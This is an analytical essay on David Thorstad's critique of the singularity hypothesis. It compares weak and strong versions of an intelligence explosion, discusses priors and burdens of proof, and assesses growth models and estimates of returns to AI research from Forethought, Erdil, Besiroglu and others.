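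So "five years of progress in one year" could mean two different things. Five years of algorithmic progress at that rate is a 243-fold gain, while five years of progress from all three sources is a gain of about 100,000-fold, roughly 400 times as much. To achieve the larger gain with a fixed stock of chips, researchers would need about ten and a half years' worth of algorithmic progress.

### Why the weak version is easier to defend

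The strong version entails the weak one, so the weak version is at least as probable. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson think it is much more probable, and there are good reasons to agree.

The weak version can be true even if returns diminish. If Chalmers' proportionality thesis holds for twenty generations of AI systems and then fails, the strong version is false, but those twenty generations might still arrive within a few years.

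World population, Thorstad's own example, did not keep growing hyperbolically. But a forecaster in 1900 who predicted only an unusually rapid rise over the next 75 years, without saying where it would end, would have been right.

The two versions also need different evidence. To support the weak version's claim of a burst, researchers need to know how the next few generations of AI will affect AI research, and they can learn something about that by studying the current generation. The strong version depends on how hard further progress will be for machines hundreds of times more intelligent than any human, and researchers have no such machines to study.

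In the abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the speaker similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are "highly improbable", but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement will quickly change AI systems' capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

Objections about speed apply to the weak version as much as to the strong one. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. If every improvement needed a new run of that length, at most four would fit into a year, and they would have to deliver five years of progress. Researchers might avoid this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. If slow steps like this keep progress close to its old pace, both versions are false.

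### Is it still a singularity hypothesis?

In Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad complained that people had begun "peddling the weak singularity hypothesis" and were using the word "weak" to back out of what advocates had said before. He did not name anyone. He did not mind people making the more modest claim, but called it "an entirely different claim" that needs a separate discussion. He said that until very recently everybody had agreed on the definition in Eden and colleagues' collection, which requires accelerating growth.

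Thorstad notes that people have understood the term "singularity" in various ways, and sets aside some weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), by the organisers of two early conference tracks on the subject, records disagreement about a singularity's causes, consequences and timescale, and about whether the resulting superintelligence would be a machine or an enhanced human.

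Chalmers, whom Thorstad treats as a leading defender of the hypothesis, distinguished three senses of "singularity" in 2010. In the loose sense, ever more rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers adopted a moderate sense, in which there is an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity. In his 2012 reply to critics, he defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence" in which each generation creates a more intelligent one. This definition does not require the growth rate to keep rising.

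So Thorstad is wrong to suggest that everyone had agreed on accelerating growth. He has a stronger case about how far machines were expected to surpass us. Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all had in mind machines far beyond human intelligence, and someone who predicts only a few years of very fast progress has dropped that part of the idea. But Kirk-Giannini and Davidson can't be accused of backing down, because they defend the strong version as well.

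The mathematical meaning of "singularity" does not settle which version deserves the name. Genewein and colleagues observe that only hyperbolic growth produces an actual singularity, but that people now use the word for the outcome of any rapid takeoff. A strict mathematical test would exclude the weak version, but it would also exclude Chalmers' definition and even the runaway in the table above, which speeds up every year but never becomes infinite.

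*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) does apply the strict test, but it uses the same two labels with different meanings. A "weak singularity" occurs when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a "strong singularity" occurs when it approaches infinity in finite time. The paper uses infinity because people disagree about how to measure intelligence and how much of it a singularity requires, and infinity exceeds any threshold they might choose. Under these definitions, the runaway is only a weak singularity. A slow climb in which machines take a century to overtake humans is also a weak singularity, even if progress during that century is never fast enough to satisfy Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's weak version.

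A more serious worry is that the weak version might be too vague to be worth arguing about. If it means only that AI will speed up AI research somewhat, hardly anyone denies it, and almost any outcome could be described as "fast enough to matter for safety". Defenders of the weak version can avoid this by predicting a specific amount, such as five years of algorithmic progress within one year. That prediction could turn out to be false, and it would be striking even if progress slowed immediately afterwards. But showing that it is likely would not answer Thorstad's paper, which is about whether growth can continue for many orders of magnitude.

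## What does Thorstad attack, and who bears the burden of proof?

Thorstad attacks the strong version, which predicts that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. As Thorstad states it, this prediction is false if growth levels off once machines are ten times as intelligent as people, however much harm those machines cause.

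Earlier critics mostly argued that general intelligence is too confused a notion to apply to machines, or that AI would not reach the human level any time soon. Thorstad has some sympathy with the first objection, but he relies on neither, partly because many AI researchers reject both. In a 2016 survey he cites, the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within 40 years and a 90 percent chance within 100.

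In his October 2025 interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad explained why critics gain little by disputing the word "intelligence". If machines' scores on a mixture of a hundred IQ tests, school exams and AI benchmarks rose ever faster until they were well beyond any human's, it would not be very reassuring to hear that this isn't really intelligence.

Some of Thorstad's critics think that the best arguments are about economic growth, which he leaves aside.

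### The structure of the case

Thorstad begins with five reasons to doubt that intelligence could grow so fast for so long:

1. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and this claim is extraordinary.
2. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.
3. One step that nobody can speed up is enough to hold back the whole process.
4. Energy, money, materials and the laws of physics all limit growth.
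5. Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it, so explosive growth in intelligence may require even faster growth in computing.

Thorstad thinks that these reasons put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion, though he does not think they make one physically impossible. He then argues that the two leading philosophical defences do not meet this burden, because Chalmers relies on a single example and Bostrom misreads the history of computer hardware. He concludes that it would be inappropriate "at this time" to place substantial confidence in the hypothesis.

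The words "at this time" matter because, even if Thorstad is right about everything else, he has shown only that arguments from 2010 and 2014 were too weak. Someone could still meet the burden of proof with a better argument, as Kirk-Giannini and Davidson try to do in *Rebooting the Singularity*.

### How improbable is it beforehand?

Thorstad explains in a footnote that an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, meaning that it is improbable before we look at the specific evidence for it. With this definition, his slogan follows from probability theory. The table shows how probable a hypothesis becomes after evidence of different strengths. Evidence of strength 10 is ten times as likely to appear if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

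| Prior probability | After evidence of strength 10 | Strength 100 | Strength 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

Evidence that would nearly settle the question for someone in the top row would barely change the mind of someone in the bottom row. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which row is right, but Thorstad doesn't give a number. He says the claim is extraordinary because the growth rates are so unusual.

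The growth rate alone can't justify a low prior for an intelligence explosion. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years, and nobody finds that incredible, because we have seen it happen. Thorstad can reply that effective compute is only an input, and that nobody has seen intelligence grow like this. That's fair, but then the low prior comes from a view about how intelligence depends on computing power, which is his fifth reason.

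Thorstad could also appeal to how long the growth has to last. A thousandfold rise takes about ten doublings, and the process could stall at any of them. If each doubling has a 70 percent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is about 3 percent. If each has a 95 percent chance, the chance of all ten is about 60 percent. The chance of each further doubling probably also rises as growth continues, because getting through eight doublings would show that many of the feared obstacles were not there. The number of doublings required is a good reason to give the strong version a lower prior than the weak one, but we can't work out how much lower from that number alone.

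In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2021), who then co-led the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to explain why a forecast can feel "too wild". He suggests that there is usually a simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely. If a founder says their company will be the next Google, we think of all the other start-ups whose founders hoped for the same. That gives us a prior, and the founder then has to explain what is different this time.

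A prior is hard to set when there is more than one simple way of looking at a claim, as there often is. Karnofsky was defending the forecast that AI will transform the world this century. If we count centuries, the prior probability that this one is the most important in human history is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If we instead consider how recently people began trying to build human-level AI, and how quickly they are increasing the effort, a report that Karnofsky cites puts the chance of success by 2100 at about 20 percent. The two estimates are not for quite the same event, but they show how much a prior can change when we change the comparison.

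For an intelligence explosion, Thorstad's comparison is with other things that grew very fast for a while. Most of them levelled off.

### World population

Thorstad's main example is world population, which a 1960 model projected to reach infinity in 2026. In a slightly simplified version of the published equation, population is inversely proportional to the number of years left until 2026.

| Year | Years left | Simple hyperbola | Actual population |
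|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 126 | 1.6 billion (starting point) | 1.6 billion |
| 1975 | 51 | 4.0 billion | 4 billion |
| 2000 | 26 | 7.8 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 1 | 202 billion | 8.2 billion |

The curve is almost exactly right after 75 years, but 50 years later it is wrong by a factor of 25. Thorstad is right that nobody can simply extend a steep trend, but the example supports a low prior less than it seems to. We know roughly why population growth accelerated and why it stopped. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) describes the standard account. When technology limits how many people can live, better technology allows more people, and more people produce more technology. This loop weakened when richer societies stopped turning their extra output into extra children. A company that gets richer from AI can turn its extra output into more AI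 workers, for as long as it can buy the chips and electricity. So the example shows that a feedback loop can break with little sign of it beforehand in the curve, but this loop broke for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

### Economic growth as a precedent

Some of Thorstad's critics think history supports a much higher prior. Karnofsky points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. One report he cites extrapolates the long-run acceleration and projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky uses this to argue that very fast growth would be less of a break with the past than people assume, which lightens the burden of proof. He doesn't treat it as a forecast, partly because growth has been fairly steady for about 200 years.

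The same issue came up in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on Riley Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*. One critic, who had read only the summary, suspected that Thorstad was failing to distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one that is still hyperbolic. The critic cited Erdil and Besiroglu, who show that growth can be hyperbolic even as new ideas get harder to find.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output depends on technology and on the stock of capital, which includes AI workers. They use an estimate from earlier research on the US economy that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32 of a doubling. If doubling the capital stock with technology held fixed raises output by more than 0.68 of a doubling, the two effects add up to more than one. Doubling both research effort and capital then more than doubles output, and growth accelerates.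 Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth (more than 30 percent a year) this century at about even, but they warn against high confidence in that estimate.

Thorstad's side replied that he never claimed diminishing returns are decisive. They are one of five reasons for doubt, which together create a need for strong arguments, and he finds the leading arguments too weak. The paper is also about a technological singularity, not an economic one.

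This describes the paper's structure correctly but doesn't refute the critic's distinction. Bostrom's hyperbolic model is hard to believe largely because it reaches infinity in only 18 months. A hyperbola that takes decades to become steep is a different claim and may deserve a different prior.

Adding up the five reasons also risks counting the same evidence twice. If the prior is low because fast growth usually ends, and fast growth usually ends because ideas and resources run out, then the general tendency of ideas and resources to run out can't lower the probability again. Thorstad can avoid this where he has evidence specific to computing, such as the rising cost of progress in chips.

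The critic then said that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. The reply called this "deeply misleading", because the fastest growth ever sustained was exponential, and what people call acceleration was a series of moves from slower to faster kinds of growth. Another commenter thought such a series sounded very much like acceleration.

Both accounts hold that growth was faster in later periods than in earlier ones, but they support different expectations about what comes next. If growth has risen in steps, the precedent is for another step, followed by faster but steady growth. That makes the weak version less surprising but gives little support to the strong one. If growth has accelerated smoothly, the strong version has some precedent too, though only a partial one, because the economy grew enormously without any individual becoming a thousand times as intelligent.

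### Does the sceptic have a burden too?

Someone who puts the probability of an intelligence explosion at one in a million is also making a strong claim about machines nobody has built. They are almost certain that growth in intelligence will level off before those machines far surpass us.

Thorstad seems to accept something like this. In a comment on the same forum about his papers in general, he said he doesn't state his own probabilities in academic work because he hasn't given adequate grounds for them. If he concluded that a hypothesis he was criticizing had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁰⁰, he said, readers would rightly object that he hadn't supported the number. When the defenders shared *Rebooting the Singularity*, they similarly noted that an academic paper can't rely on priors that its authors have made up without published evidence. So neither side states the prior that Thorstad's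 first reason depends on.

Expert opinion doesn't supply it either, but does count against a very low figure. The 2022 working paper version of Thorstad's article reports that the median respondent to the 2016 survey gave a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and that over half gave more than 40 percent to a weakened form of the argument for an intelligence explosion. These answers are hard to reconcile with his view that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

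The strong version still bears the heavier burden of proof, because it requires growth to continue through every stage of a long process, while a sceptic needs it to fail at only one. This justifies a prior well below even odds, but I don't see anything in Thorstad's first reason that justifies one as low as 1 in 10,000. With a prior between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, good evidence about the next few generations of AI could change a reasonable person's mind.

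One forum commenter complained that it was unclear what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of an intelligence explosion happening. Thorstad gives one indication in his paper, where he invites defenders to supply a plausible measure of intelligence that shows consistent exponential growth, and says that nobody has. Such a measure wouldn't prove that the growth will last, but researchers can look for one now.

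### From "implausible" to "undersupported"

Thorstad's wording became milder between the working paper and the article that *Philosophical Studies* published in 2024.

| Subject | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The growth assumptions | "implausible" | "undersupported" |
| How much credence to give the hypothesis | "very low" | "low" |
| The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom | "fail to support" the assumptions | "do not sufficiently support" them |
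| Whether its falsity should be uncontroversial | Yes | Yes, "though others may disagree" |

The change in the top row is the most important, because an assumption called implausible is probably false, while one called undersupported might well be true. But the published article still describes the hypothesis as improbable, so Thorstad had not retreated to saying only that the arguments are weak. The milder wording may not reflect a change of mind. In the same forum comment, he said that he often tries to be even more noncommittal than his published papers suggest, so that readers can decide how badly an argument fares.

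In the October 2025 interview, Thorstad said he was "pretty hesitant" about forecasting AI. He said sceptics had embarrassed themselves too, by announcing that AI would never do something that it then did six months later. He was still critical of the hypothesis, and thought that people who expect radically superintelligent AI soon often fail to give adequate grounds.

He also acknowledged that there were now "counter models", including one from the research organisation Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked when they wrote their paper. He said he had more often met other responses, such as a retreat to the weak version, and complained that people kept sending him blog posts and forum threads instead of rigorous papers. A reader deciding how much to believe has to weigh the counter-models wherever they were published, though a philosopher can reasonably choose what to answer in print.

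## Can AI researchers outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas?

The second of Thorstad's five reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish near the surface are caught first. The rest are deeper and warier, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks.

His evidence comes from medicine, farming and computing. Drug companies won US approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, yet growth in crop yields per acre dropped by 15 percent. From 1971 to 2014, chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years,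 while research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold.

The chip figure comes from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

In semiconductors, research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen and research effort rose by about the same factor, so the pace of Moore's law held steady.

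Thorstad grants that human researchers struggle partly because they have to master an ever larger stock of knowledge, something machines do well. But he argues that AI researchers would still face fishing-out, where new discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up. He calls fishing-out "a feature of problems, not agents", because any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first.

That is right, but it concerns only the first factor. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research produces, not about how much research AI systems would do. In a self-improvement loop, the amount of research grows because each advance lets the same chips do more of it. Thorstad overlooked this in a blog post, where he concluded that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, progress must slow down even when AI systems do all the research. His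 paper doesn't make that mistake, but it doesn't compare the two factors.

### Machines that write papers

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the comparison with a toy example. At first, the available chips can run one machine, which writes one research paper a month. The papers reduce the computing power each machine needs but don't make the machines smarter. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two machines.

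Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two machines need three months to write six papers, and four machines need four and a half months to write 18, so progress is slowing down.

Now suppose the next doubling takes three papers and the one after that takes four and a half. Two machines finish the first of these in a month and a half, and four machines finish the second in just over a month. Progress speeds up, even though each doubling takes 50 percent more work than the last.

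Ideas get harder to find whether or not an intelligence explosion occurs. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last, so that a workforce that has also doubled finishes it in the same time. To predict an explosion or rule one out, we therefore need to know how much harder ideas get, not just which industries have falling research productivity.

### The condition for acceleration

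Economists usually describe this race with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it looks like this:

progress = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, progress is the increase in A per unit of time, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ (delta) sets the overall productivity of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much output increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, but if it is below 1, output less than doubles because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

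The condition for acceleration follows in three steps:

1. Divide both sides by A to get the percentage growth rate, which is δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. This is Thorstad's fishing-out effect.
2. Let AI systems do all the research. The amount of AI labour is then the number of chips, C, times the efficiency of the software, so L = C · A.
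3. Substitute this for L. The growth rate becomes δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β).

If the number of chips stays fixed, only A changes. As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Dividing λ by β gives r, the returns to research, so growth speeds up when r exceeds 1.

When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the related rule that each extra percent of cumulative research, after allowing for duplication, changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent. At r = 1.2, growth gets 0.2 percent faster, and at r = 0.8 it gets 0.2 percent slower.

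Notation varies between papers. Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A after the substitution, 1 + λ − β. His threshold is also 1, but other values of r differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, r is 5 in the sense used here and 1.8 in Ord's. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes φ (phi) for 1 − β and gives the condition as φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent. It adds that the condition applies only if AI labour can readily replace the computing power used in experiments.

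The table shows what different values of r would mean if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes two months. Forethought's rough guess is that full automation of AI research might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 5 years | 170 years | 175,000 years |
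| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 15 months | 4 years | 27 years |
| 1 | the same time | 10 months | 20 months | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 of the time | 8 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 2 | 0.71 of the time | 6 months | 7 months | 7 months |

Whether r is slightly above or below 1 makes little difference at first. With r at 0.8, software still becomes 32 times as efficient in 15 months, which might well be fast enough to matter for safety. This supports the weak version, provided that automation causes the initial jump in speed. The difference is decisive for the strong version, because a millionfold gain takes 17 months at r = 1.2 and 27 years at r = 0.8.

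Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles. This is true, but the growth of the AI workforce compounds over the same cycles. At r = 1.2, research productivity falls about 320-fold over ten doublings of efficiency, far more than it fell in semiconductors. The AI workforce grows 1,024-fold over the same period, so efficiency ends up growing about three times as fast as it did at the start.

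### What the chip figures imply

Thorstad's own example gives a high value of r. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold over the same period, which is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about 5. Each doubling of transistor density took only about 14 percent more research than the one before.

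If the number of chip researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors per chip, Moore's law would have accelerated dramatically. On these figures, self-improvement with the same returns to research would speed up, although Thorstad presents semiconductors as a reason to expect it to slow down.

Forethought cites similar figures from earlier work by Davidson, who measured computing power per dollar instead of transistor density. Davidson estimated that r was about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought warns that these values may be too high.

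Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r for the US economy as a whole is much lower, at about 0.32, the same figure that Erdil and Besiroglu used. At that value, each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research as the last. Research productivity fell in both semiconductors and the wider economy, even though r is about 5 for semiconductors.

AI software may not resemble chips. Designing learning algorithms is a different problem from designing transistors, and the easy discoveries may run out at different rates. The chip figures also leave out how soon an improvement adds labour to the loop. A better algorithm can run on existing chips almost at once, while a better chip design adds no labour until somebody manufactures the chips. And an average over 43 years is weak evidence about the next ten doublings. Thorstad notes that most forecasters expect Moore's law to end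 this decade or think it already has.

The chip example shows that r can stay well above 1 for more than twenty doublings in a field where research productivity is falling, but it doesn't show that AI software will improve explosively. Thorstad's second reason needs evidence that AI software is more like the US economy than like semiconductors.

### Estimates for AI software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software. Each estimate required data over time on how quickly the software became more efficient and how much research went into it. For most kinds, they took the rate of improvement from published studies and measured research effort by the number of people publishing on the subject.

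The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. It works well if both have been growing steadily for a long time, but it can be very inaccurate otherwise. Suppose a new field has ten researchers every year and its software keeps improving. Research effort is not growing, so the naive method gives an infinite r. The method doesn't account for the total research done so far, which grows quickly when a field is young even if the number of researchers does not.

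The error can be large, as it is for Stockfish, a leading chess program whose developers test proposed improvements on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency from 2013 onwards and measured research effort by the number of tests per day. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full growth model to the data, they got 0.83, which would make the loop fade instead of accelerating.

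For the other fields, they had only one figure for the average rate of progress. They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a wide range of possible values and narrows it to those that fit the data. The middle 90 percent of the starting range for r ran from 0.03 to 37.5.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Central estimate of r | 90 percent range | Naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
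| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn a task) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but the whole range is above 1 only for SAT solvers. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, the two fields closest to modern AI, r has a better than 75 percent chance of exceeding 1, assuming that the growth model is right and that the number of authors is a good measure of research effort. Erdil and colleagues stress that they can't test the model with so little data and call their conclusions tentative.

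Kirk-Giannini and Davidson rely on these figures in *Rebooting the Singularity*, and a reader of their draft found mistakes in the figures they quoted. The draft gave r as 1.51 for linear programming, where the central estimate is 1.08, and put the bottom of the range for computer vision at 0.082 instead of 0.82. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged that 0.082 had a misplaced decimal point. The 1.51 was a naive estimate. He had meant to use naive estimates throughout, but for reinforcement learning the draft gave the central estimate of 1.58 instead of the naive 1.66.

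Correcting these mistakes barely affects the argument, but the choice of method matters more. Kirk-Giannini prefers the naive estimates because they depend less on the details of a statistical model. Erdil and colleagues recommend the statistical estimates instead, because the naive method relies on the same growth model and adds other problems. Kirk-Giannini's worry has some merit, since Erdil and colleagues admit that one of their starting assumptions tends to push r down when progress is slow. But the naive estimate is higher in all four fields, and in chess, where the data are best, it is about three times too high. For computer vision the two methods agree almost exactly, so the choice between them barely changes that figure.

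### What the estimates leave out

A bigger problem is that none of these figures measures A, which in the model determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. The computer vision figure measures how much computing power it takes to train a system, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much practice a system needs. Forethought acknowledges this, but argues that developers can use more efficient training to build larger and more capable systems. That is plausible, but there is also no measurement of how many extra researchers a more capable system is worth.

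The choice of whom to count can also reverse the result. Computer vision systems became twice as efficient every nine months, and a naive r of 1.45 implies that the number of researchers doubled about every 13 months. If only a small group at the leading laboratories produced the important advances, and that group doubled every six months, r would be about 0.67. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a new field, narrow groups often grow much faster than broad ones because they start from almost nothing. A narrow count therefore tends to give a lower r.

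They found an even more basic problem when they reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' data on the US economy. Productivity and the number of researchers had both risen so steadily that 66 years of data contained about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. A standard test could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They did find a statistically significant effect for Stockfish.

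This weakens Thorstad's evidence, because if researchers were not driving growth, a fall in growth per researcher does not show that ideas got harder to find. Erdil and colleagues say that a similar criticism applies to the other industries Bloom and colleagues studied. But the criticism does not support the case for an explosion either, because if extra researchers make no difference, λ is close to zero and even a very large number of AI researchers would achieve very little. The more sensible reading is that researchers do matter, but these data are too poor to show how much.

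More recent estimates support the same conclusion as the figures for computer vision. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They describe the uncertainty as substantial.

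These results are less independent than they may look. Ho also co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, and Davidson co-wrote the Forethought report, Chan and colleagues' paper and *Rebooting the Singularity*. All of them use Jones's growth model or something close to it. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* notes that this is only one of the two main approaches in current growth theory, although people in the effective altruism movement have almost always used it to predict the effects of AI. If the model is wrong, better data on r would not correct the forecasts based on it.

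### Would twice as many copies do twice as much research?

Every estimate of r so far is based on data about human researchers. To apply these estimates to AI, we have to assume that adding AI researchers increases progress in the same way that adding human researchers does.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model includes a parameter, γ (gamma), for how the number of AI researchers grows with effective compute. Its default value is 1, which means that doubling effective compute doubles the number of researchers. They also assume that ideas get harder to find at the same rate for AI researchers as for human ones. With γ included, the condition for acceleration becomes γ · r > 1. If γ were 0.7, doubling effective compute would provide only 1.6 times as much research labour, and r would have to exceed 1.43, which is almost exactly the central estimate for computer vision.

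The reader who found the mistakes also objected to setting γ at 1. Doubling the time that a chatbot spends thinking or training does not make its answers twice as good. OpenAI's results show that accuracy rises linearly only when computing power rises exponentially. Running a second copy of an AI system also differs from hiring a second researcher, because the copy is identical to the original, while a new researcher brings different ideas, training and experience.

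Kirk-Giannini replied that accuracy is the wrong comparison, because copies of an AI researcher would work on many tasks in parallel instead of all trying to improve one answer. He imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented machine learning researcher at a leading laboratory, and suggested that a hundred copies of her would contribute no less than a hundred newly hired engineers. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. The laboratory would have to hire from a limited pool of talent, so each new engineer would tend to be less able than the one before. He concluded that γ is approximately 1.

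The reader agreed that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected the gains to shrink as the copies multiplied. A company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots, and science has often advanced through collaboration and fierce disagreement between different people. The reader also doubted that five copies of a chatbot would produce research ideas five times as good as one copy's, and suspected Kirk-Giannini of imagining AI as a little person inside the computer.

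Part of this dispute disappears once we separate the number of copies of an AI researcher from the value of their work. If a company halves the computing power needed to run one copy, it can run twice as many on the same chips. Twice as many copies may not get twice as much done, but the growth model already accounts for this with the parameter λ.

Each side has found a real difference between AI and human researchers, and the two differences affect r in opposite directions. Past estimates of r reflect the variety of human researchers. If identical AI copies duplicate each other's work more than people do, λ will be lower for AI, and so will r. The estimates also reflect the declining quality of new recruits, a problem Erdil and colleagues mention too: the last researcher hired may be less productive than the average one. Copies of the best researcher avoid this problem, which would make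 r higher for AI than the human data suggest.

Kirk-Giannini's comparison with new hires is more convincing for a hundred copies than for a million. A laboratory can easily give a hundred Avas different problems, but a million Avas, far more researchers than any laboratory now employs, are more likely to run short of promising directions that don't overlap. Developers could reduce the overlap by training their AI researchers on different material or by using several different models, though that would use some of the computing power they had saved.

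Chess gives some idea of how much duplicated work can slow research. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimate λ at about 0.39, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only about 30 percent. The difficulty of finding new ideas also grew fairly slowly, with β at about 0.48. With these values, each doubling in a self-improvement loop would take only about 6 percent longer than the last. If r were the same but λ were 1, each would take about 16 percent longer. So r determines whether the loop speeds up or slows down, but how quickly depends on the difference between λ and β.

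### How long could r stay above 1?

Even a reliable estimate of r would describe only the past. The strong version requires r to stay high while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed stock of chips can do.

The data cover a longer period than Chalmers' comparison between Turing and an average human. Computer vision systems became about 10,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2022, doubling in efficiency every nine months. An r of 1.4 for that period is an average over 13 doublings, so it partly answers Thorstad's complaint that defenders of the hypothesis rely on a single moment in history. But these are gains in efficiency, and Thorstad's fifth reason concerns whether such gains bring comparable gains in intelligence.

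Forethought sees no reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research. Those systems will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient. But as with Chalmers' argument about room above the human level, r could drop below 1 long before researchers approach the limit.

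Even if r fell below 1, progress would not stop immediately. Suppose that λ is 1, and that r is 1.4 for ten doublings and 0.7 after that. After the tenth doubling, growth is about seven times as fast as at the start. Growth then slows, but it takes almost seven more doublings to return to its original pace. By that time, software is more than 100,000 times as efficient as it was at the start. Sceptics who expect r to fall below 1 eventually therefore also have to say when they expect this to happen.

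Forethought's forecast adjusts the historical estimates both up and down. It starts with values such as 1.4 for computer vision and 4 for algorithms in general. The 4 is the 28 percent annual improvement in a typical algorithm divided by the roughly 7 percent annual growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. Forethought is rightly particularly cautious about this figure, because it comes from applying the naive method to a very indirect measure of research effort.

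It then argues that the true value could be up to twice as high, because better training combines with other improvements, such as better fine-tuning and software that helps a model use tools. Another doubling is plausible because efficiency studies miss most of the gains in what AI can do. The resulting best guess is about 1 to 4.

Finally, Forethought cuts this range to about 0.5 to 2, because past progress happened while researchers were getting more chips for their experiments. In a software intelligence explosion, they would not get any more chips.

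These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they are as large as the disagreement they are meant to settle. In the table above, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 170 years at the bottom of Forethought's final range and seven months at the top. Forethought concludes that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely", which is about the strongest conclusion that a range with 1 in the middle can support.

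Holding the number of chips fixed simplifies the mathematics, but companies will presumably keep buying chips and AI systems will help design better ones. If the same AI researchers improve both software and chips, the returns add together in the simplest version of the model, so an r of 0.8 for software and 0.3 for hardware would be enough for acceleration.

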